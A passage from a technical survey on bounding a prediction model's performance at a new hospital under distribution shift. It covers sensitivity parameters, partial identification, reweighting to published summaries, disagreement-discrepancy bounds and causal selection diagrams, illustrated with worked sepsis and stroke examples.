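These values of η are further from zero than the changes in the log-odds of overall mortality, which are −0.80 and 0.95. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number changes the overall odds by a smaller factor, because very high and very low probabilities barely change. An analyst who used the changes in log-odds as η, instead of solving the equation, would have made the range too narrow.

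The model's Brier scores are no clear improvement on those from predicting 18.6% for every patient, which would be about 0.09 at a mortality of 9.3% and 0.27 at 37.2%. A shortage of data may explain this. Half of the source is about 215 patients, of whom about 40 died, and the regression had 20 variables. The estimator's outcome regression had equally few deaths. More flexible regressions gave similar results, but they used the same patients.

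The trial recorded the target patients' outcomes. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports that 17.4% of the trial's surgery patients died within ten years (95% confidence interval 13.6% to 21.4%). The two groups also had similar covariates, so an η close to zero would probably have been about right. The assumed range easily included the true mortality, which is reassuring, but this was an easy test. Comparing the curve with the Brier score in the trial arm would be a harder test.

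### Sensitivity and specificity across several studies

Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, extend the tilt to sensitivity:

$$\text{Sens}_T(\eta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathbf 1\{\text{flagged}\}\,p_\eta(X)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_T\big[p_\eta(X)\big]}$$

To calculate specificity, the analyst replaces $p_\eta$ with $1-p_\eta$ and counts the patients whom the model doesn't flag. Suppose hospital B flags everyone with a prediction above 10%, which means all its long-stay patients. As the odds of sepsis go from half to double those at A, sensitivity falls from 86.7% to 84.0%, and specificity rises from 42.2% to 47.5%. Sensitivity changes little here because the tilt adds septic patients to both the flagged and the unflagged group.

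With several source studies, each study has its own η, because each may differ from the target by a different amount. The target prevalence determines each η. After tilting, all the studies should give the same outcome probabilities for a patient with given covariates, and the analyst can test this because every study has outcome data.

A failed test shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not for which study. A passed test is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, since the target may differ from all the studies in a way that no single odds ratio describes. If the analyst accepts the assumptions, any weighted average of the studies' estimates is valid as long as the weights add up to 1. The usual meta-analysis weights, which favour the most precise studies, are no longer the best choice, because the estimates all use the same sample of target patients and so aren't independent.

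The paper's application to lung cancer screening assumes no tilt. It uses data from two large US trials to estimate a model's performance among the roughly 8.5 million Americans eligible for screening, represented by 219 survey participants. Adjusting for covariates alone raised the estimated sensitivity from 61% to 84% and lowered the estimated specificity from 67% to 41%. An analyst who examined hidden differences without first making this adjustment would have started from the wrong estimates.

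### Letting the odds ratio vary between patients

The tilt gives one value of the risk for each η, so varying η traces a curve. The curve leaves out hospitals where the hidden difference affects some patients more than others. A more cautious analyst can instead cap the odds ratio and let it take any value up to the cap for each kind of patient. The table compares the two approaches at hospital B when the odds of sepsis can be anywhere from half to double those at A.

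| Measure at hospital B | Same odds ratio for everyone | Odds ratio varies by patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.074 to 0.179 | 0.074 to 0.179 |
| Sensitivity | 84% to 87% | 64% to 95% |

The ranges for the Brier score are identical because both of the model's predictions are below 50%. Higher odds then raise every patient's expected loss, so the worst case doubles everyone's odds, as the tilt does. For predictions above 50%, higher odds lower it. Suppose half of a model's predictions are 20%, half are 80%, and all are correct at the source. With the same limits, the tilt gives a Brier score between 0.160 and 0.173, but the cap gives 0.107 to 0.240.

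The difference is large for sensitivity, even at hospital B. Sensitivity is lowest, at 64%, when the odds double for emergency arrivals, whom the model never flags, and halve for long-stay patients. No value of η can produce this combination.

Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, place the cap on the hidden factor. They assume that, among people with the same covariates, no value of the hidden factor is more than Γ times as common in either location as in the other. This is close to the marginal sensitivity model, in which Γ limits how much knowing the hidden factor could change the odds that a person comes from the target population. They study treatment effects, but the same idea applies to a model's loss.

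A cap of this kind is looser than the same cap on the outcome odds. If the hidden factor could determine the outcome completely, Γ = 2 would allow a 20% probability of sepsis to become 10% to 40%. The odds could be up to 2.7 times as high as at the source, and the expected loss for long-stay patients could range from 0.10 to 0.28. Analysts who compare results from different papers therefore need to check which quantity Γ limits.

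Nie and colleagues find the bounds by using linear programming to search over all the weights that the cap allows for each source patient. They warn that these bounds are often too wide to be useful, partly because the weights can change the patient mix, for example by making young people more common when both locations have the same age distribution. They therefore require the weighted source patients to match the target's average covariates. For the long-stay patients, the cap alone gives a range of 0.08 to 0.32. Adding the simplest such condition, that the weights average 1, narrows it to 0.10 to 0.28. Matching the averages also gave narrower intervals in their simulations.

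An analyst can also limit the outcome probabilities directly. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, do this where outcomes are missing because of past decisions, such as a doctor's decision not to test a patient for a heart attack. The analyst states how far the outcome probability among untested patients may differ from that among tested patients with the same covariates. They argue that such limits are easier to judge than limits on how hidden factors influenced past decisions. They also show that the marginal sensitivity model and a related model by Paul Rosenbaum imply limits of this form, so the paper's results cover both models.

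For squared error, the worst-case bound uses the highest allowed outcome probability for patients with predictions below 50% and the lowest for the rest. True and false positive rates are harder to bound because each is a ratio, and changing the outcome probabilities changes both its numerator and its denominator. Rambachan and colleagues compute these bounds with a linear-fractional program, an optimisation problem whose objective is a ratio, and show that the estimates converge quickly to the true bounds even with machine-learning regressions.

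The researchers applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences, they found that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to vanish.

### Bounds from the strength of omitted variables

A hidden variable distorts an estimate of target risk only if it predicts the model's loss and also differs between the two populations. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, turn this into a bound by adapting earlier work on causal effects. They assume that conditional transportability and overlap would both hold if the analyst could observe every relevant variable. The error from adjusting for only the observed ones is then at most

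$$|\rho|\;C_Y\,C_D\;\sigma\,\nu$$

The data determine two of these quantities. $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in predicting the loss from the observed variables, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared density ratio. The other three are sensitivity parameters. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation in loss that the omitted variables would explain, $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase $\nu^2$, and ρ is the correlation between their effects on the loss and on the density ratio.

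For hospitals A and B, σ is 0.21 and ν is 1.41. If frailty would explain 4% of the remaining variation in loss and raise the average squared density ratio by 9%, the error is at most 0.017 even with a perfect correlation, so B's Brier score is between 0.098 and 0.132. To judge whether 4% and 9% are plausible, the analyst can leave out a variable both hospitals record, such as lactate, and calculate the same two percentages for it.

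Lin and colleagues tested the bound on competition mathematics problems that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had probably seen in training. The target was a set of altered versions of those problems. Adjusting only for the differences that text-analysis models could detect overestimated performance, especially when the alterations changed the reasoning required. The bound reached the true performance only because the researchers increased the sensitivity parameters until it did, so the experiment did not test whether an analyst without target outcomes would have chosen large enough parameters.

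### Does one odds ratio fit every patient?

Some evidence favours a single η. In the heart-failure data mentioned earlier, mainly the baseline probability varied between centres, and a single odds ratio for each centre would produce this pattern in a logistic model. A single η is also exactly right under label shift, where it equals the change in the log-odds of prevalence.

In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) doubt that the conditions for label shift often hold. Developers commonly adapt a model to a new prevalence with the Bayes' rule adjustment described earlier, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. They show that, for a yes-or-no marker, this adjustment assumes the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. To see when that could be true, they use a simple causal model in which a person develops a disease only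 if a universally required cause is present, together with either the marker (such as a BRCA1 mutation for breast cancer) or some alternative cause. They find no easily explained way for these causes to vary between populations while both sensitivity and specificity stay constant.

In their numerical example, all three causes are more common in the target, and prevalence rises from 47% to 62%. The odds of disease rise by a factor of 1.3 for people with the marker and 1.9 for those without it. A tilt with a single η, matched to the target's prevalence and marker frequency, would multiply everyone's odds by 1.76. It would put the probability of disease at 84% with the marker and 51% without. The true figures are 80% and 53%, so using one η causes only small errors here.

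The paper's simulations also suggest that one odds ratio is a useful approximation, although no method was best in every scenario. When the causes tended to rise and fall together, multiplying the predicted odds by the prevalence ratio lost less information than leaving the predictions unchanged. Applying a common odds ratio to the three causes instead of to the predictions did better still, but these scenarios favour that method because they resemble its assumption.

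The error can be much larger when a hidden difference affects only one kind of patient. Suppose again that 20% of hospital B's patients develop sepsis. With one η for all patients, the model's sensitivity is 85%. If all the extra sepsis occurs among emergency arrivals, perhaps because B's emergency department receives sicker patients, sensitivity is 60%. If it all occurs among long-stay patients, sensitivity is 90%. The Brier score changes less, at 0.154, 0.169 and 0.151 respectively.

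Varying η can't reveal this problem, because the analysis makes the same assumption at every value of η. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) has a similar limitation for treatment effects. It assumes that a site's characteristics shift the average outcome under each treatment by the same amount for everyone there, and it acknowledges that its sensitivity analysis can't assess violations of this assumption.

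Outcomes from other hospitals can inform the sensitivity analysis. *Association of early chloride-bicarbonate joint phenotypes with in-hospital mortality* applies a model from one intensive-care database to another and measures its calibration with two regressions. The first estimates a single shift in the log-odds for all patients, which is the kind of shift the tilt applies. The second also estimates a calibration slope, which is 1 if the shift doesn't depend on predicted risk.

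If the predictions are well calibrated at the source, a slope of 0.7 would mean the odds ratio is about 1.6 times as high for a patient with a 5% prediction as for one with a 20% prediction, so a single η would describe the difference between those two hospitals poorly. A slope of 1 is weaker evidence in favor of a single η, because the odds ratio could still vary between patients with the same predicted risk, such as older and younger ones. An analyst with outcomes from several hospitals could estimate the odds ratio at each hospital separately for emergency arrivals and long-stay patients, and use the spread of the estimates to choose between a single η and a cap.

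## Ranges of performance from weak assumptions and partial data on the target hospital

An analysis that uses a tilt or a cap on the odds ratio starts from conditional transportability and varies how badly it fails. In partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski developed, the analyst instead works out what the data imply with no assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each narrows the range. A reader who rejects the last assumption can still use the range reported before it was added.

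### What the data imply on their own

Suppose a hospital has been using a model and knows the outcomes of 70% of its patients. The model was right about 90% of them. Nobody knows how often it was right about the other 30%, so its overall accuracy $A$ satisfies

$$0.7\times 0.9\;\le\;A\;\le\;0.7\times 0.9+0.3$$

or 63% to 93%. The width of the range equals the share of patients with missing outcomes, so more patients followed up equally poorly would not narrow it. If the model was right about at least half of the missing patients, the range becomes 78% to 93%. If it did equally well whether or not the outcome is missing, accuracy is exactly 90%. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" describes the cost of moving down this list: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

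A range is valid if the true value must lie inside it whenever the assumptions hold. A valid range is sharp if no narrower range is valid. The range from 63% to 93% is sharp because the model could have been wrong about every missing patient or right about every one. A range from 50% to 95% would be valid but not sharp. When a range is too wide to use, better mathematics might narrow it if it is not sharp, but only more data or another assumption can narrow a sharp range.

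*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) tests Manski's bounds for treatment effects in simulations. The bounds were conservative but contained the true effect in nearly every run. In one scenario, two algorithms that are more elaborate than Manski's method returned the same bounds as it did.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) also apply this thinking to prediction in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*. They argue that developers should stop relying on cross-validation and shared test sets, and instead evaluate an algorithm across every training sample that could have arisen, every population that could have produced the sample, and every population in which someone might use the algorithm. They illustrate this with predictions of patient illness, and acknowledge that the computation is often demanding.

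### Patients unlike any at the source

When a hospital has no outcomes of its own, the data alone allow any accuracy from 0 to 100%. Suppose 80% of its patients resemble patients at the source, and the other 20% resemble nobody there, perhaps because they are on dialysis and the source hospital had no dialysis unit. If conditional transportability holds for the 80%, the analyst can reweight the source data to estimate the model's accuracy among them. Say it is 90%. With $a$ for the unknown accuracy among the remaining patients,

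$$A=0.8\times 0.9+0.2\,a,\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

so accuracy is between 72% and 92%. Both ends are attainable, so the range is sharp.

Assuming that the model is no more accurate for unfamiliar patients than for familiar ones lowers the top of the range to 90%. Assuming that it is at least as accurate as a coin toss for unfamiliar patients raises the bottom to 82%. The second assumption can fail. For example, a model that uses high creatinine as a sign of acute kidney injury could be wrong about most dialysis patients, whose creatinine is always high.

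The analyst also has to decide which patients count as familiar. If a stricter definition leaves 40% of patients unfamiliar, and accuracy among the rest is still 90%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. A looser definition gives a narrower range but requires conditional transportability to hold for more patients.

### A known prevalence

Some hospitals know how common the outcome is, even if they can't link it to individual predictions. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, and a trial run of the model on its records flags 15% of patients. Let $t$ be the share of all patients who are both septic and flagged. False alarms then make up $0.15-t$ of patients and missed cases $0.10-t$, so

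$$A=1-(0.15-t)-(0.10-t)=0.75+2t$$

The smallest possible $t$ is zero, when the model flags only patients without sepsis. The largest is 10%, when it flags every septic patient. Accuracy is therefore between 75% and 95%, and this range requires no assumption about how the hospital differs from the source. Sensitivity is $t/0.10$, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Septic and flagged ($t$) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
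|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| 1.5% (flagging at random) | 78% | 15% | 85% | 10% |
| 5% | 85% | 50% | 89% | 33% |
| 10% | 95% | 100% | 94% | 67% |

The model's accuracy is at least 75%, but a model that never flags anyone would be 90% accurate here. This model is more than 90% accurate only if its sensitivity is above 75%.

The previous section used prevalence to choose η, which required assuming the same odds ratio for every patient. The range here allows for any pattern of sepsis among patients, so it does not narrow down the model's sensitivity.

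Every measure in the table depends only on $t$, so the hospital can calculate all of them from any one. PPV is probably the easiest to estimate, because clinicians need to review only flagged patients. If they review a random 100 of them and find that 40 had sepsis, $t$ is about 6%, sensitivity about 60% and accuracy about 87%. Because of sampling error, sensitivity could still be anywhere from roughly 46% to 74%, even if the 10% prevalence is exact.

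Knowing the prevalence within groups can also narrow the range. Suppose half of the patients are over 65. Sepsis occurs in 18% of them and in 2% of the younger half, but the model flags 10% of the older half and 20% of the younger. True positives can therefore make up at most 10% of the older patients and 2% of the younger ones, so $t$ is at most 6%. The hospital can then conclude that sensitivity is at most 60% without checking any individual predictions.

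The same figures can show that an assumption is false. If the model's sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 90% at the source, and both stayed the same at the target hospital, it would flag 8% + 9% = 17% of patients at a prevalence of 10%, but it flags 15%. Unless sampling error explains the difference, sensitivity or specificity must have changed.

An uncertain prevalence widens the range. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, accuracy is between 70% and 100%.

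### Published summaries from the target

Privacy rules and commercial interests often prevent hospitals from sharing patient records, but many publish summaries such as mean age or the frequency of common diseases. A reweighting of the source patients can represent the target hospital only if it reproduces the summaries that hospital has published.

Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for younger patients without diabetes, 30% for older patients with diabetes, and 10% for everyone else, at both the source and the target. The target's error rate then depends only on its patient mix.

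| What the target has published | Possible error rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% to 30% |
| 50% of patients are older | 7.5% to 20% |
| 50% are older and 40% have diabetes | 9.5% to 15.5% |
| The same, and 25% are both | 13.3% |

In the third row, the unknown is the share $j$ of patients who are both older and diabetic, which can be anything from 0 to 40%. The error rate is $0.095+0.15j$. With more characteristics, the analyst can find the ends of the range by linear programming. A published mean age can be used in the same way but gives a wider range, because a hospital with many very young and very old patients can have the same mean as one where everybody is middle-aged.

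These ranges assume that patients of the same type have the same error rate at both hospitals. Without that assumption, patients of the same type can have different weights. The summaries alone then allow any error rate from 0 to 100%, because every type includes some patients with correct predictions and some with incorrect ones, so the analyst needs to limit the weights. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on an earlier method that lets each person's unknown chance of entering a sample vary between two fixed limits. If the source error rate is 10.5% and those chances differ by at most a factor of four, the target error rate is between 3% and 32%.

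Miratrix and colleagues narrow such ranges by adding assumptions about the shape of the outcome's distribution, such as symmetry. They apply the method to the test scores of Aymara students in Chile. Shape assumptions could help with a continuous outcome such as length of stay, but they help little with a yes-or-no error. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) instead requires the weights to match known population figures, including covariate means. Because a sample never matches a population exactly, the paper relaxes each requirement enough that the true weights satisfy it with a chosen level of confidence.

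### One reweighting among many

In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) use the same information to produce a single estimate. They weight the source patients to reproduce the published summaries, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible, and compute the model's performance, including its AUROC, on the weighted patients. The summaries can include the outcome's prevalence and the average characteristics of patients with and without it, which clinical papers often report in their first table.

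Choosing the closest weighting is an assumption too. Suppose that in the diabetes example the source has 50% younger patients without diabetes, 10% younger with it, 25% older without it and 15% older with it. In the closest weighting that makes 50% of patients older and 40% diabetic, 26% are both, and the error rate is 13.5%. This weighting keeps the odds ratio between old age and diabetes at 3, as at the source. If the two are less closely linked at the target, the error rate could be as low as 9.5%, and no one could tell from the published figures.

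In their simulations of such hidden changes, the model's AUROC fell from about 0.85 at the source to 0.73 at the target. With 5,000 patients, the estimate was off by an average of 0.011 when the correlations between features differed little between the two populations, and by 0.043 when they differed strongly. Even the larger error is well under half the error of roughly 0.12 from assuming that the source AUROC still applied.

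They then tested the method on UK primary-care records, using models that predict intestinal surgery or death within three years of a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis. They repeatedly split 9,469 patients in England into training and test sets, and estimated the models' AUROC in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They also split the English patients by age and left age out of the models, to imitate a hidden difference. The estimates were generally close to the actual values, and the method helped most when they used patients over 34 to estimate AUROC in younger ones, where the actual change in AUROC was large. All of these patients came from one records database, so the test barely covered differences in how hospitals record data.

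A harder test used three scores that predict stroke in women with atrial fibrillation, with full UK records but only published summaries from the external databases. For one score, ATRIA, the 95% confidence interval of the estimated AUROC overlapped the actual AUROC in three of six databases. In two others, the estimate was closer to the actual AUROC than the UK AUROC was. Results for the other two scores were similar.

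A nominal 95% interval that misses half the time is too narrow. It accounts for the sampling of patients but not for the choice of one weighting among many, and definitions of stroke may also have differed between databases. A true range would run from the lowest to the highest performance over every weighting that fits the summaries. El-Hay and Yanover derive a variant that comes closer to this by looking for weights that make the model's loss high, but their hospital results are for the single estimate.

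The method can sometimes detect a lack of overlap. For example, if the target hospital reports a treatment that no source patient received, no weighting of the source patients can reproduce that treatment's frequency.

### A critic that disagrees as much as possible

A hospital with full covariate records but no outcomes can compare the model's predictions with those of a second model. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source patients and disagree with it as much as possible on target patients. The critic represents a possible relationship between covariates and outcomes that fits the source data but would make the model perform poorly at the target hospital.

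The disagreement discrepancy $\Delta$ is the share of target patients on whom the two classifiers disagree, minus the share of source patients. If the critic were always right, $\Delta$ would be exactly the increase in the model's error rate. The bound is

$$\text{error}_T\;\le\;\text{error}_S+\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target patients and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that sampling error breaks the bound. For $\delta$ = 1% and 10,000 patients from each hospital, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 target patients, as few as some of the paper's tests had, it is about 19 points.

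The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true outcomes. Unlabelled data can't prove this, but they can give a rough indication. Rosenfeld and Garg compute a score from how the critic's training progresses, and it correlates roughly with how tight the bound is. They note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They defend it by arguing that the critic is trained to make the model fail, whereas nobody chose the true outcomes for that purpose. They also assume that the same rule links covariates to outcomes in both populations, so the assumption about the critic gives no protection if, say, unrecorded frailty differs between hospitals.

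Suppose the invented sepsis model flags patients with a predicted probability above 50%. No patient exceeds that threshold, so the model flags nobody. Its error rate is 8% at hospital A and, under conditional transportability, 14% at B. The critic that raises the bound most classifies every long-stay inpatient as septic. It disagrees with the model on 20% of patients at A and 60% at B, so the bound is 8% + 40% = 48%, before the sampling term. This 40-point difference equals the total variation distance between the two patient mixes, which is the largest difference any critic could produce. An unrestricted critic therefore gives the earlier total variation bound, applied to the patient mix. Only restricting the critic to simple rules can improve on that bound, and the premise becomes less plausible as the restriction tightens.

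Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to linear functions of either a neural network's internal features or its final class scores, which carry less information. They tested the bound under many kinds of shift on 11 image datasets, one of which (Camelyon) is medical.

### Coverage, tightness and the overlap-aware version

The critic's two aims conflict for patients who are common in both populations. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this conflict makes the resulting bound needlessly pessimistic. Their overlap-aware version gives less weight to disagreement on target patients who could easily have come from the source population. The weights come from a separate classifier trained to tell the two populations apart.

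The next table gives their comparison at $\delta$ = 1%. Coverage is the share of shifts in which the actual accuracy was no lower than predicted, and the gap is the average difference between actual and predicted accuracy. The last two columns are for models trained to make source and target data look alike. The threshold method is the one by Garg and colleagues described at the start, which estimates accuracy but doesn't try to bound it.

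| Method | Coverage | Gap (points) | Coverage, look-alike training | Gap, look-alike training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold method | 29% | 6.6 | 20% | 8.3 |
| Original bound, features | 100% | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 |
| Original bound, class scores | 99% | 15.3 | 75% | 8.8 |
| Overlap-aware, features | 99% | 25.4 | 93% | 16.6 |
| Overlap-aware, class scores | 93% | 11.9 | 73% | 7.4 |

An estimate that erred equally often in both directions would have 50% coverage, so the threshold method tends to be too optimistic. The original bound, computed from class scores, is much safer and still informative for many image tasks. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported nearly the same figures for it and had predicted the failures in the last two columns. Look-alike training removes the differences that a critic relies on, so the critic disagrees little with the model even when the model is doing badly. A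 hospital should therefore ask how a vendor trained a model before relying on this bound.

With class scores, the overlap-aware bound is 3.4 points tighter than the original, but it fails in about 7% of shifts instead of the nominal 1%, so its stated guarantee doesn't hold. When it failed and the original bound held, it overstated accuracy by only 2.5 points on average. Whether the tighter bound is worth the extra failures depends on the use.

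Its extra assumption also looks doubtful for hospitals. Mishra and Liu assume that, where the populations overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to the target error rate than to the source error rate. Hospitals A and B have the same two kinds of patient, so their populations overlap completely. Applied strictly, the assumption would leave no patients on which the critic could disagree with the model, and the bound would be 8%, below B's actual error rate of 14%. The assumption fails because B has more of the patients who are hard to predict. In practice, the weights are less extreme. With samples of equal size, a long-stay patient would get a weight of 75%, which is enough for the critic to keep disagreeing with the model on those patients.

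No efficient method can maximise the disagreement directly, so both versions train the critic on a smoother substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes the substitute can miss the true maximum even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Their replacement found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But for small values of $\delta$, bounds based on either substitute failed more often than they should.

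The flaw does not arise for a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis, because the original substitute and the replacement are then equivalent. A more basic problem for such outcomes is that the method bounds only the overall error rate. If only 2% of patients develop sepsis, a bound that is typically 12 to 15 points too high can't distinguish a useful model from one that never flags anyone. For the hospital with 10% prevalence and 15% of patients flagged, the error rate can't exceed the sum of the two, 25%, and this limit requires neither a critic nor its premise.

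## Ranges of performance from causal diagrams

Clinicians who know two hospitals can often say how practice differs between them. For example, they may know that doctors order lactate tests more readily at hospital B than at hospital A, but see no reason why sepsis should develop differently there. A selection diagram records this knowledge, and an analyst can use the diagram to calculate a range for a model's performance.

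### Marking the mechanisms that may differ

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means the first helps determine the second. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unrecorded cause. A selection diagram adds a square node pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between sites. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) draws one for two populations with different age distributions, and another for two populations with the same age distribution but a characteristic that depends on age differently in each.

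The analyst makes the strong assumptions by leaving squares out. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, explain that a variable without a square must have the same mechanism at both sites, including the same distribution of any unrecorded causes. In their example, an unrecorded factor affects both blood pressure and the use of a diabetes drug. If the factor is more common in one population, both variables need a square.

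*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) defines a quantity as transportable if it has the same value in every model that fits both the available data and the causal diagram. Like most early work on the subject, the paper concerns the effects of treatments. A quantity that is not transportable may still be partially transportable if the data and the diagram confine it to a range. Park and Lee add that, for an error rate, this range must exclude some values between 0 and 1, since every error rate lies between those limits.

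The invented sepsis model illustrates all three cases. Suppose patient type (emergency arrival or long-stay inpatient) affects sepsis, and only patient type has a square. If hospital B's patient mix is known, the Brier score there is transportable and equals 0.115. If the mix is unknown, the score is not transportable, but it must lie between 0.0475 (all emergency arrivals) and 0.16 (all long-stay inpatients). If sepsis has a square too, the score could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.9025, the lowest and highest losses any single patient can produce.

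Data on more patients from hospital A would not narrow the range of 0.0475 to 0.16, because they contain no information about B's patient mix. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) makes the same point about non-transportable quantities in general. Data from a different source might narrow the range. If a third hospital is known to have the same patient mix as B, the analyst can combine its mix with A's conditional risks and get a single value.

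### Replacing unknown causes with response types

Jalaldoust and colleagues give a general method for more complicated diagrams. Unrecorded causes are an obstacle because they could be anything, from genes to a doctor's hunch. But if the recorded variables are discrete, unrecorded causes matter only through how they make each variable respond to its recorded causes, and the number of possible responses is finite. The idea comes from work by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl on treatment effects.

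In the paper's two-variable example, a yes-or-no covariate affects a yes-or-no outcome, and an unrecorded cause affects both. The covariate could be whether a patient receives a preventive drug, and the outcome whether the patient has a stroke. Every patient then belongs to one of four response types.

| Response type | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No stroke | No stroke |
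| Always | Stroke | Stroke |
| Protected | No stroke | Stroke |
| Harmed | Stroke | No stroke |

Of the two source sites, site 1 has the same stroke mechanism as the target, but prescribing may differ there. Site 2 shares the target's prescribing mechanism, but strokes may arise differently. The model predicts a stroke for everyone who does not receive the drug. It is wrong for about 9.5% of patients at site 1 and about 5% at site 2. The data for site 1 are as follows.

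| Site 1 | Stroke | No stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 4.75% | 72.25% |
| No drug | 18.25% | 4.75% |

The analyst requires shared mechanisms to match, so the target has the same proportions of the four response types as site 1 and the same share of patients on the drug (14%) as site 2. The types must also reproduce the source data. For instance, the 18.25% of site 1's patients who had a stroke without the drug must all be "always" or "protected". Within these constraints, the analyst searches for the proportions of types and the pattern of prescribing at the target that give the model its highest error rate.

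### The bound in the two-site example

If no unrecorded cause affected both prescribing and strokes, the error rate at the target would be transportable. Stroke rates with and without the drug would be the same as at site 1, so the model would be wrong about 6.2% of patients on the drug and 20.7% of the rest. With 14% of patients on the drug, the overall error rate would be 18.6%.

When the diagram includes the unrecorded cause, doctors at the two places may give the drug to different types of patient, and the worst-case error rate is far higher. Suppose that 72.25% of patients are "never", 18.25% are "always" and 9.5% are "harmed", proportions that can reproduce site 1's table exactly. Suppose also that doctors at the target give the drug only to "always" patients. The model is then wrong about everyone except the 4.25% of patients who are "always" but don't receive the drug, so its error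 rate is 95.75%.

No compatible target has a higher error rate. In site 1, 18.25% of patients had a stroke without the drug, so they are "always" or "protected". The model is wrong about such patients only if they are "always" and receive the drug. At most 14% of the target's patients receive it, so the model is right for at least 4.25%. The same constraints also allow an error rate of zero.

Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error rate of only 0.18 for this model and conclude that it performs well even in the worst case. Their figure is close to the 18.6% that would hold without the unrecorded cause, and far below the maximum their own constraints allow. The numerical search that produced 0.18 presumably stopped early; the theory is not at fault. An ordinary solver would find the exact maximum for this example, because the objective and constraints are linear and there are few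 unknowns. The error matters because the paper also describes this model as the best possible in the worst case. Predicting a stroke for everyone has the same worst-case error rate as the model, 95.75%, so the diagram and data give no reason to prefer the model to that rule.

### The neural version

A yes-or-no variable with $k$ yes-or-no causes has $2^{2^k}$ response types, which is 4 for one cause, 256 for three and over four billion for five, so listing them soon becomes impossible. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore also represent each mechanism by a neural network that takes the variable's causes and random noise as inputs. The sites share the network for any variable that the diagram does not mark with a square. Training adjusts all the networks to fit the source data while making the prediction model's loss at the target as high as possible.

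The method saves work by breaking the target population into parts that do not share unrecorded causes. If the diagram shows that a part is the same at one of the sources, the analyst can learn it directly from that source's data with any kind of model. That part then stays fixed during the search, and only the remaining parts need adversarial training.

With these changes, the analyst can study images but no longer gets an exact solution. The theorem that the bound is valid and as tight as possible assumes unlimited data and a search that finds the true maximum. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the networks to raise the loss, can stop at a local maximum below the true one, making the estimated worst-case loss too low.

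The paper's second method, for discrete variables, draws 10,000 compatible models at random and takes the highest risk among them. Its upper bounds match the neural ones in the two-site example. This agreement gives little reassurance that either method finds the maximum, because the highest risk among many random draws can also be well below it.

### Experiments with simulated data and coloured digits

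In a larger simulation, ten variables cause the outcome, and a variable $W$ shares an unrecorded cause with the outcome. The outcome and $W$ both cause $Z$, which could represent a symptom. The ten causes and $W$ have squares. The next table compares three models. Its last column follows directly from the simulation's equations and the diagram.

| Model's inputs | Error at the two sources | Error at one simulated target | Worst case the diagram allows |
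|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% and 4% | 49% | 100% |
| Causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% and 5% | 4% | 10% |

The model that performs best at both sources is the most fragile. It uses $W$ as a stand-in for the unrecorded cause, so it would be wrong about everyone at a target where $W$ took the opposite value. The neural search found a target where this model's error rate is about 90%, which is enough to expose the problem. For the model based on $Z$, the highest error rate the search found was 5%, half the possible maximum.

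The third model has low error even though $Z$ is a consequence of the outcome, not a cause. $Z$ is a better predictor than the causes in every compatible target because the mechanism that produces it is shared. Developers who want a model to work everywhere sometimes restrict it to causes of the outcome, which would exclude $Z$ here.

The main experiment tested whether classifiers could identify digits of five or greater in images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the correct answer for 90% of images at one source and 80% at the other, and only the mechanism for colour had a square in the causal diagram. The researchers tested one classifier with ordinary training and two trained with methods meant to make them robust. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest risk among the sources, and invariant risk minimisation is designed to find patterns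 that predict equally well at all of them.

| Classifier | Worst-case error found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.65 |
| Trained on grey images | 0.25 |

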